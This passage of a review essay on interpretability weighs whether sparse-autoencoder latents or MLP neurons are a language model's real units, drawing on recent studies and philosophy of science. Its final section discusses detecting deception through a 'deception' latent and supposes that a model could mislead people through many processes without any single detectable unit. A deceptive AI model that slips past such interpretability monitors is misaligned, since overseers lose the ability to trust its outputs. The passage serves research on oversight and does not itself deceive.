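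The paper reports that the model can describe the contents of these representations, control them when instructed, reason with them and apply them to different tasks. They make up only a small part of its internal activity. When researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the model uses these representations, because the lens itself doesn't guarantee that training what a model would say also changes how it acts.

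The paper also claims that these directions are "mechanistically privileged", because they connect with the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other representations do. The connections with earlier layers are more informative, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, which partly ensures that they connect with later layers.

But the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an activation vector can be decomposed into these directions in many ways, as the paper acknowledges. The paper limits how many directions are used, and calls the choice of limit somewhat arbitrary. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express. The evidence therefore supports treating this class of representations as privileged, but does not establish one correct list of units within it.

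Ablation, steering and end-to-end training can show that a network uses the information in a latent, but not whether it divides that information the way the dictionary does. Parameter decomposition comes closer to identifying the individual units the network computes with, though so far only in a small model.

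## Do the network's own neurons supply a better basis?

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are already part of the model, so nobody needs to train them separately. They have a privileged basis, which SAE latents in the residual stream lack. But for several years most interpretability researchers thought single neurons usually had no clear meaning. In 2026, several groups argued that this was a mistake.

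### How a nonlinearity fixes the axes

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose inputs are 1 and −1. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate them back afterward, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and the second rotation returns it to (1, −1). The rotated layer therefore computes a different function. Without the ReLU, the two rotations would cancel for every input. *AERO* (2024) draws the same contrast for the MLP layers of transformers, where removing the nonlinearity lets the hidden representation rotate freely.

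One can reorder the neurons in a ReLU layer, or multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number, without changing what the network computes. The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries leave much the same freedom, but they require strong assumptions about the data. For neurons, the restriction to these two changes follows from the architecture, so everyone who examines a given network finds the same neurons, whatever text or random seed they use.

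In theory, the residual stream has no such fixed axes. Even RMSNorm, a common normalization step, doesn't supply any, because rotating the stream before this step has the same effect as rotating it afterward (*ARO*, 2026). *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes an exception when normalization layers scale each coordinate by its own learned factor, as they can.

The training algorithm can also favour some axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares training runs on a matrix-fitting task before and after a rotation. Ordinary gradient descent reached the same solution both times, while Adam's solution changed by about a third of its size. The algorithm acts only during training, whereas a neuron's nonlinearity acts every time the network runs.

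Many current language models use gated neurons, whose activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are the dot products of the layer's input with two weight vectors, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by a and adds the result to the residual stream. Since a can be positive or negative, researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly active pole responds to approximately one input direction. It then works much like a transcoder latent, reading from one direction and writing to another.

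### Why researchers left neurons

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network, but not a natural unit for human understanding. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls how poorly neurons scored at the time. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron got 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

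Superposition offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, since a network with more features than neurons would have to mix them. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise in other ways. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three, including features that are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

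Anthropic also tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the nonlinearity. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the new function, SoLU, discouraged superposition but made the model perform worse. An extra normalization step restored the performance, but the researchers suspected that it did so partly by allowing superposition to return through small activations.

### Circuits made of neurons

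Arora and colleagues reexamined neurons by comparing circuits, the sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" rather than "likes". They fixed all the units outside a proposed circuit at their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also fixed the units inside the circuit instead, to check that the preference disappeared.

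SAE latents had seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons, but Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes of method. One was to use the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP layer's output, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. But an MLP layer also has more neurons than output coordinates, so the comparison changes the number of units as well as the axes.

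They also changed how they ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between two values of a unit's activation, and the result can be noisy in deep networks. They instead used RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation because it holds parts of the model's nonlinear operations at their values for the current input. A neuron's score is this gradient multiplied by the difference in the neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, similar to the best results from SAE latents.

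A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, so the team tested readability on a harder task than subject–verb agreement. They asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups in Anthropic's earlier work with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

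These interventions show that the neurons matter and that their labels predict some of their effects. But people chose the 23 neurons and the six groups, and steering the group they called "state" didn't change the model's top answer. The team acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The case that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, makes a claim about neurons in general. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% aren't yet understood.

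The essay also reinterprets the classic evidence for superposition, which came from InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

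Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained a version with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Smaller versions were also mostly interpretable, because their neurons covered wider categories, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated things. This is evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret, but it doesn't settle the question for language models.

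Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on related functions during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". People can easily invent a connection between two meanings after the fact, so such a chain is convincing only if someone has seen the intermediate steps. Cammarata followed neurons through training, but presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis.

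*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The strong activations that remain are also the easiest to describe.

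The team then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into modes, each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token and replace the real values with the predictions. In the neuron's high-activation range, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the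 neuron. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" whether the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, and an automatic description based on them doesn't mention "John".

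Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

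The 1% figure is consistent with earlier studies that found polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that contributed one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in another would not count towards it.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give evidence that single neurons hold several concepts. Their method scores every token against a neuron's weight vector, then searches for nearby vectors on which a few tokens score much higher than the rest. After finding one, which they call a vocabulary channel, they exclude its main tokens and search again, up to 50 times.

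Removing one channel from a neuron's weights suppressed the matching part of its behaviour and left other parts intact. The team also had a language model write examples to fit each channel's description, then checked whether these examples activated the neuron more than neutral text did. Scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for the closest SAE latents. Because the researchers chose how many times to search, the number of channels doesn't indicate how many concepts a neuron holds. The channels might also be related in the way Cammarata describes. But if removing a channel can suppress one part of a neuron's behaviour without the rest, the neuron isn't the smallest meaningful unit.

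Neurons can be useful without being the smallest units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons, and on which text?

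The 2.9% result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that every token uses all the neurons. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
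|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as model size increased in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. By this measure, larger models have more active neurons to explain on each token.

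Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they were explaining a single choice between two verb forms. The 23-model study had to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text, which involve grammar, facts and style. It also kept the most active neurons, and a very active neuron can have little influence on the output.

The original figure of 7.8% also covers only part of the model, because Tigges and colleagues left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. With all the neurons ranked together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss limit.

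The router might explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity too. If it sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the neurons in that expert will seem specialised. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens as when the router did. The study hasn't tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

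These counts weaken the argument that weak activations can safely be ignored. If a dense model needs a fifth or more of its neurons, then many activations matter besides the few strongest. But the counts don't show that the neurons lack clear meanings. A model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one function, and inneratom-ai has yet to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

The descriptions might also work only on familiar text. Replying to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability should help predict behaviour in new situations. The post proposes testing the neurons on random words, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should also predict more than one could guess from reading the prompt. Unlike SAE latents, neurons don't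 change with the researcher's dataset, but their labels can.

### What counts as one job?

Cammarata's percentages depend on how strictly a rater judges whether a neuron represents one concept or several. One neuron's strong activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. A lenient rater might treat these as a single concept with related topics, where a strict one might count several. Cammarata acknowledges this, notes that the number of weak activations included is also a choice, and warns against treating the 90% as precise.

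Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test to measure how easily examples for different units can be told apart, with and without weaker activations. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse than the latents when they came from the whole range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also reports that even neurons important for a particular concept behave polysemantically. Different concepts tended to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap, so a range of a neuron's activity might have a clearer meaning than the whole neuron.

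An average can also hide differences between groups of neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta Neurons", which have close counterparts in other models. In a series of vision–language models, the share of Rosetta Neurons that raters judged to have a single meaning rose with model size, while the share among other neurons fell. The same architecture gives both groups a privileged basis, so the difference must come from what the neurons learned.

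### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

If neurons are real units of computation, methods that don't start from neurons should sometimes find them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same neuron with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7.

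Neuron features made up a minority of each dictionary, but they were active far more often than other latents. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity. They were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features also help to explain why runs with different random seeds disagree. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents raised the number of matches only to 22,000, so it levelled off near the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

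In the TopK transcoders, many of the remaining latents had also changed surprisingly little during training. Their encoder directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of neuron features kept almost no similarity to theirs. This effect depends on the method, since most active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder moved far from their starting values.

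The team also compared each transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how small changes in a layer's input affect its output, with that of the real MLP. The similarity was about 0.3 both for all latents and for neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the other latents. This test somewhat favours neuron features, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. The agreement between seeds is better evidence, since nothing in an ordinary transcoder's training rewards a latent for matching a single neuron.

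Neurons aren't better for every purpose. With a trained linear correction, the strongest neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Neurons were also poor at representing specific two-word phrases. The researchers selected the best latent for each of 1,500 phrases, and the example that activated it most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons, this almost never happened. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the model itself represents such phrases as units.

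### Is a privileged axis a concept?

A network with random weights also applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so its neurons are as privileged as those of a trained network, even though they don't represent anything the network has learned. A privileged basis therefore identifies the directions on which the nonlinearity acts, but establishing what a neuron means requires further tests. To interpret a neuron, people or AI agents still have to choose the examples, write the labels and decide when two of its jobs are related.

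The network may also spread one concept over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". At one layer, the model activated three polysemantic neurons rather than a dedicated "red" neuron. Some transcoder latents at that layer combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. In this case the dictionary's latents match the concept better than the neurons do, even though the nonlinearity acts on the neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly finds that principal components explain the activity of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, more completely and more understandably than neurons do.

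How closely neurons match concepts may depend on how many neurons the network has. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model with a very wide MLP in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. Its neurons scored 43% higher on automated interpretability than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, the compression led to superposition.

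In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that ordinary language models need this kind of compression in their neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also notes that the parameter decomposition of Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. That comparison comes from a small model, and the number of components depends partly on the decomposition method.

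Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the connections between neurons could still be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that interference weights could remain even with a perfect set of features. The same is true of neurons, which also connect to each other through the residual stream.

### Neurons along a curve

Goodfire has also published research that treats manifolds as the units to look for. Thomas McGrath worked on both Tigges and colleagues' paper and Michaud and colleagues' study of feature manifolds. Tigges and colleagues list manifolds among the alternatives that would have counted against neurons if single neurons had rarely played identifiable roles.

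The two views can describe the same computation. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight transcoder latents that each peak at a particular distance from the start of a line, like those in Gurnee and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Seven of the eight each closely followed the activity of a single neuron. The model can therefore represent this distance along a curve in the residual stream while individual neurons respond to parts of that curve.

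Similarly, Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Together, these neurons write the circular patterns that the model uses for decimal numbers. The neurons carry out the calculation, and the patterns describe what their outputs have in common. Shabalin and Piotrowski identified transcoder latents that match these neurons. Removing the latents' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

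But neurons can't be the only units, because attention heads read the residual stream through linear maps, not one neuron at a time. In Haiku, the boundary heads compare the character count with the line's width by aligning two curves. A list of MLP neurons could explain how the model refines those curves, but not how attention compares them.

For some variables, the choice of neurons may also be partly arbitrary. A layer can pass on a point (x, y) from a circle exactly with four ReLU neurons that read x, −x, y and −y, just as an SAE can with four latents in opposite pairs. Rotating all four reading directions by the same angle and adjusting the output weights to match leaves the layer's output unchanged for every point. Training could produce either version. Removing one neuron would affect different parts of the circle in each version, so the neurons are real parts of both networks, even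 though the two networks have only the circle in common.

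## If several dictionaries fit equally well, is any of them real?

Changing only the random seed can replace more than half of an SAE's latents, as Paulo and Belrose found. Suppose two such dictionaries are equally sparse and reconstruct the activations equally well. One could take four views of them:

- One correct dictionary exists, and current methods haven't found it.
- Only what all good dictionaries have in common is real.
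- A dictionary is real to the extent that it compresses and predicts, so several can be real at once.
- Dictionaries are tools, and the best one depends on the purpose.

### One correct dictionary

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the belief in a single correct dictionary the "One True Decomposition". They find this belief in much of the field's language, including a 2024 review's description of the goal as finding a network's "ground truth" features. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about an unlimited dictionary is another version of the belief.

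Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that there is no right answer. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets, TopK SAEs found nearly all the true features and BatchTopK SAEs found almost none. Someone who had tried only BatchTopK might have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to recover. But the researchers built that dataset from a fixed list of features, and a trained network may not have such a list.

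Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, doubts two assumptions behind the search for a correct dictionary. The first is that everything a network represents has its own direction. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both held, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the network.

Smith gives the example of a counter in a computer program that tracks how many times the program has repeated a step. The counter has a precise function but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could have a similar variable, and the texts that activate it most might look meaningless. A direction's role can also vary with context. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, although the texts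 that activated them most outside that task suggested something narrower.

Smith also argues that a system can know something without a separate representation of it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If a long search favours one move over another, the program must represent its choice somewhere, but it may have no unit that represents the reason. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

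These objections are strong against the idea of a complete catalogue of nameable directions, but weaker against the idea that a network has definite parts. A loop counter in a program, for example, is a real variable whether or not anyone can label it.

### Too little evidence, or nothing to find

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language with only the speakers' behaviour as evidence. Two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do and still disagree about what a sentence means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's thesis implies that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* stresses that the problem isn't a shortage of evidence, because "there isn't anything there to be found".

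Philosophers distinguish underdetermination, where the evidence doesn't settle which answer is right, from indeterminacy, where there is no fact to settle. Either can arise when several dictionaries fit equally well. In the colours and shapes example, activation vectors alone can't establish whether the network treats "blue square" as a unit, but the weights of later layers might. This is underdetermination, because the evidence existed but the SAE's loss didn't use it.

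There may be no fact about which of several rotated dictionaries for a circle is correct, depending on how the network's next layer reads the circle. If that layer has many neurons that read directions spread evenly around the circle's plane, no pair of axes has a special role, and examining every weight would only confirm this. But if the layer has just four neurons, which read x, −x, y and −y, its weights do pick out a pair of axes.

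Interpretability researchers have far more evidence than Quine's linguist, because they can inspect every weight and rerun the network with any part changed. This can settle many questions in principle, but testing every combination of just 100 latents would take about 10³⁰ runs, so some facts may be impossible to establish in practice.

Full access also can't settle which level of detail is correct. A dictionary with one base64 latent and another with several narrower ones could both correctly predict what happens when researchers remove their latents. Williams and colleagues compare this with neuroscience, where a neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation and a process involving ion channels in another. Neither level is more real, and further experiments wouldn't make either one the correct place to stop.

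### Patterns that compress the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a criterion under which several descriptions can be real. He was asking whether beliefs are real, and he began with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with some errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the errors takes fewer bits if there are few errors. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

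More than one pattern can pass this test. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer, and both get rich. Dennett then has them interpret a person's beliefs. Each predicts the person's behaviour well overall, but they sometimes disagree, and neither can learn from the other's successes. Dennett thinks there may then be two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact about which one describes the person's actual beliefs.

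The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival translations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett's Brown and Jones disagree more seriously, because they make different predictions. Two dictionaries that are rotations of each other and give identical reconstructions are like the two temperature scales. Two SAEs that leave different parts of the activations unexplained are more like Brown and Jones, since each treats as noise something the other describes.

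However, when two dictionaries predict different effects for an intervention, researchers can run the intervention and use the result to improve one of them. Dennett's case requires a disagreement that remains after any such improvement, and nobody has shown that two SAEs disagree in this way.

Compression also doesn't show that a pattern belongs to the model. The patterns that SAEs find in networks with random weights are real by Dennett's standard, but those networks didn't learn them.

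### Description length as a tie-breaker

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a similar idea to choose between SAEs. They imagine sending an activation vector to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. The message has to identify the active latents and give their strengths, which takes at most about

description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits used for each strength. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376.

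At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would take many bits. The formula gives a total of about 2,006 bits, but the paper reports 13,993, apparently because it multiplies where the formula adds. With either figure, the ordinary SAE has the shortest description, although it loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose none.

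The team then compared SAEs that reconstructed images of handwritten digits about equally well. The narrowest SAEs learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned latents that looked like whole digits. An SAE of intermediate width, whose latents resembled pen strokes, gave the shortest description. An overly large dictionary can therefore score worse than a smaller one on description length even when it scores better on L0.

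But the winner depends on how we write the message. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each, while another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The larger dictionary always has a lower L0. If we encode each latent separately, the average costs in bits per input are:

| How often A and B occur together | Two latents | Three latents |
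|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% of inputs (correlated) | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Encoding each latent separately favours two latents when the features are independent and three when they are strongly correlated. But if we encoded the whole combination of latents at once, both dictionaries would need the same number of bits, 0.94 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, because they describe the same four possibilities (neither feature, A, B or both). Description length would then not favour either dictionary.

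Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately so that people can understand each one without keeping track of the others. That is a good reason to prefer a dictionary for human use, but it isn't evidence that the network divides its activity the same way. The result also depends on the precision of the numbers and on how much reconstruction error the researchers allow.

### Choosing a dictionary for a purpose

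Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose describe feature discovery as looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further.

Williams and colleagues defend this approach with explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models suited to different aims. A dictionary that is good for controlling a model's output might be poor for explaining how the model generalises. Two teams with different aims could then use different dictionaries without either being wrong.

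This view fits how researchers already use SAEs, and it doesn't require them to prove that a dictionary is unique. But it doesn't explain why some tools work better than others. Dennett points out that a nautical chart of the Maine coast is more useful to a sailor there than a road map of Kansas because the chart is accurate about the coast. Similarly, researchers' purposes determine which facts about a model matter to them, but don't change those facts. If a latent helps them predict how an edit will change the model's answers, the dictionary must have captured something about the model.

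### What should stay the same

One way to identify those facts is to look for what different dictionaries agree on. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) argues that scientists often use this kind of agreement, which he calls robustness, as a criterion of reality. We trust that a table is real partly because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions would deceive both senses in the same way.

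Wimsatt describes four steps, which can be adapted into an invariance test for dictionaries:

1. Collect dictionaries that fit about equally well but have different seeds, sizes, encoders and training texts. Include methods with different assumptions, such as neurons or parameter decomposition.
2. Express the claim as something that researchers can measure with every method, and check which results agree.
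3. Find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any disagreements.

Some properties are much more likely to pass than others:

| Property | What happens when the dictionary changes |
|---|---|
| Subspace covered by a group of latents | May survive even if each latent changes |
| Distances between inputs within that subspace | Should survive if both dictionaries reconstruct that part accurately |
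| Topology, such as whether values form a loop or a line | May survive even if distances change |
| Effect of removing the whole subspace | Should survive if the subspaces match |
| Number of latents | Changes with the dictionary size |
| Boundaries between latents | Can change with the seed, size or encoder |
| Labels | Can change with the latents, the examples and the person or model describing them |

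One dictionary might describe a circle of weekdays with seven latents and another with twelve, with different boundaries and labels. Both could still place the days in the same order around the same loop. The claim that the model represents weekdays on a loop would then hold across both dictionaries, but the claim that it has seven weekday units would not.

SAEs that reconstruct activations well will agree on the distances between those activations, so this agreement is weak evidence that their features are the model's own. Agreement is stronger evidence when the SAEs could have disagreed, for example about which small subspace represents the day of the week or how the model behaves when that subspace is removed.

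Requiring every dictionary to agree would also be too strict. If Korznikov and colleagues had counted a feature as real only when BatchTopK found it too, they would have rejected almost all the features they put into the data. Wimsatt's last step matters because a disagreement might mean that a unit is an artefact of one method, or that another method failed to detect it.

### When agreement is misleading

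Agreement between methods is good evidence that a unit is real only if the methods are at least partly independent. Suppose each of four independent methods has a 20% chance of reporting a particular unit that doesn't exist. The chance that all four report it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if the methods share an assumption that has a 10% chance of making all four report it, that chance rises to at least 10%.

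Wimsatt gives an example from evolutionary biology. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups as well as individuals. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. When Michael Wade tested this with flour beetles, group selection had a large effect. He then found five unrealistic assumptions common in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Because the models shared this bias, their agreement was not independent confirmation.

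SAEs can have the same problem, because runs with different seeds still share the sparsity penalty's bias towards merging features. SAEs may also share a seed. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same one. Another team had matched latents across layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

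### A latent labelled "deception"

Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active on passages about lies and fraud, and an automatic description calls it "deception". This could support several claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. **This direction correlates with deceptive text.** The correlation has to hold on new passages, including ones with different subjects and styles. Other dictionaries don't matter yet because the claim is only about this direction.
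2. **The model's activations distinguish deception from similar things.** The distinction has to hold for jokes, fiction and honest mistakes, and has to survive a change of seed, size and encoder. It should also be clearer than in a network with random weights.
3. **The model uses this distinction.** Changing the matching subspace in each dictionary has to affect the same behaviour in the same way, while equally large changes elsewhere shouldn't.
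4. **The model has a concept of deception.** The same information has to play a consistent role across tasks and languages. For example, it should help the model recognise a con artist in a story, spot a misleading advertisement and predict what a deceived person will believe. Interventions should affect all of these abilities in ways that fit together.

These four claims could all still be true if another SAE had separate latents for fraud, bluffing and white lies instead of a single deception latent. But that split would count against the further claim that deception is one unit of the model's computation. To support that claim, researchers would need evidence that the network processes the single direction differently from the three narrower ones.

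Dictionaries could also agree on a subspace that researchers have mislabeled. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what it represents. The same direction might represent deception, falsehood or secrecy. To tell which, researchers need examples where these differ. For instance, someone can deceive using only true statements, and an honest mistake is false but not deceptive. If the latent responds to the mistake and not to the misleading truth, "falsehood" is a better label than "deception", no matter how many dictionaries contain that latent.

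Having a concept of deception is also different from deceiving, since a model needs the concept even to summarise a crime novel honestly. On the standard philosophical definition that Williams and colleagues describe, deception means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Whether language models have intentions in this sense is controversial. Testing a deception detector also requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which training more SAEs wouldn't provide. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't yet have the examples it needs.

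An inactive deception latent isn't proof of honesty either. If Smith is right about tacit representation, a model could mislead people through the combined effect of many processes, even if no unit represents deception.
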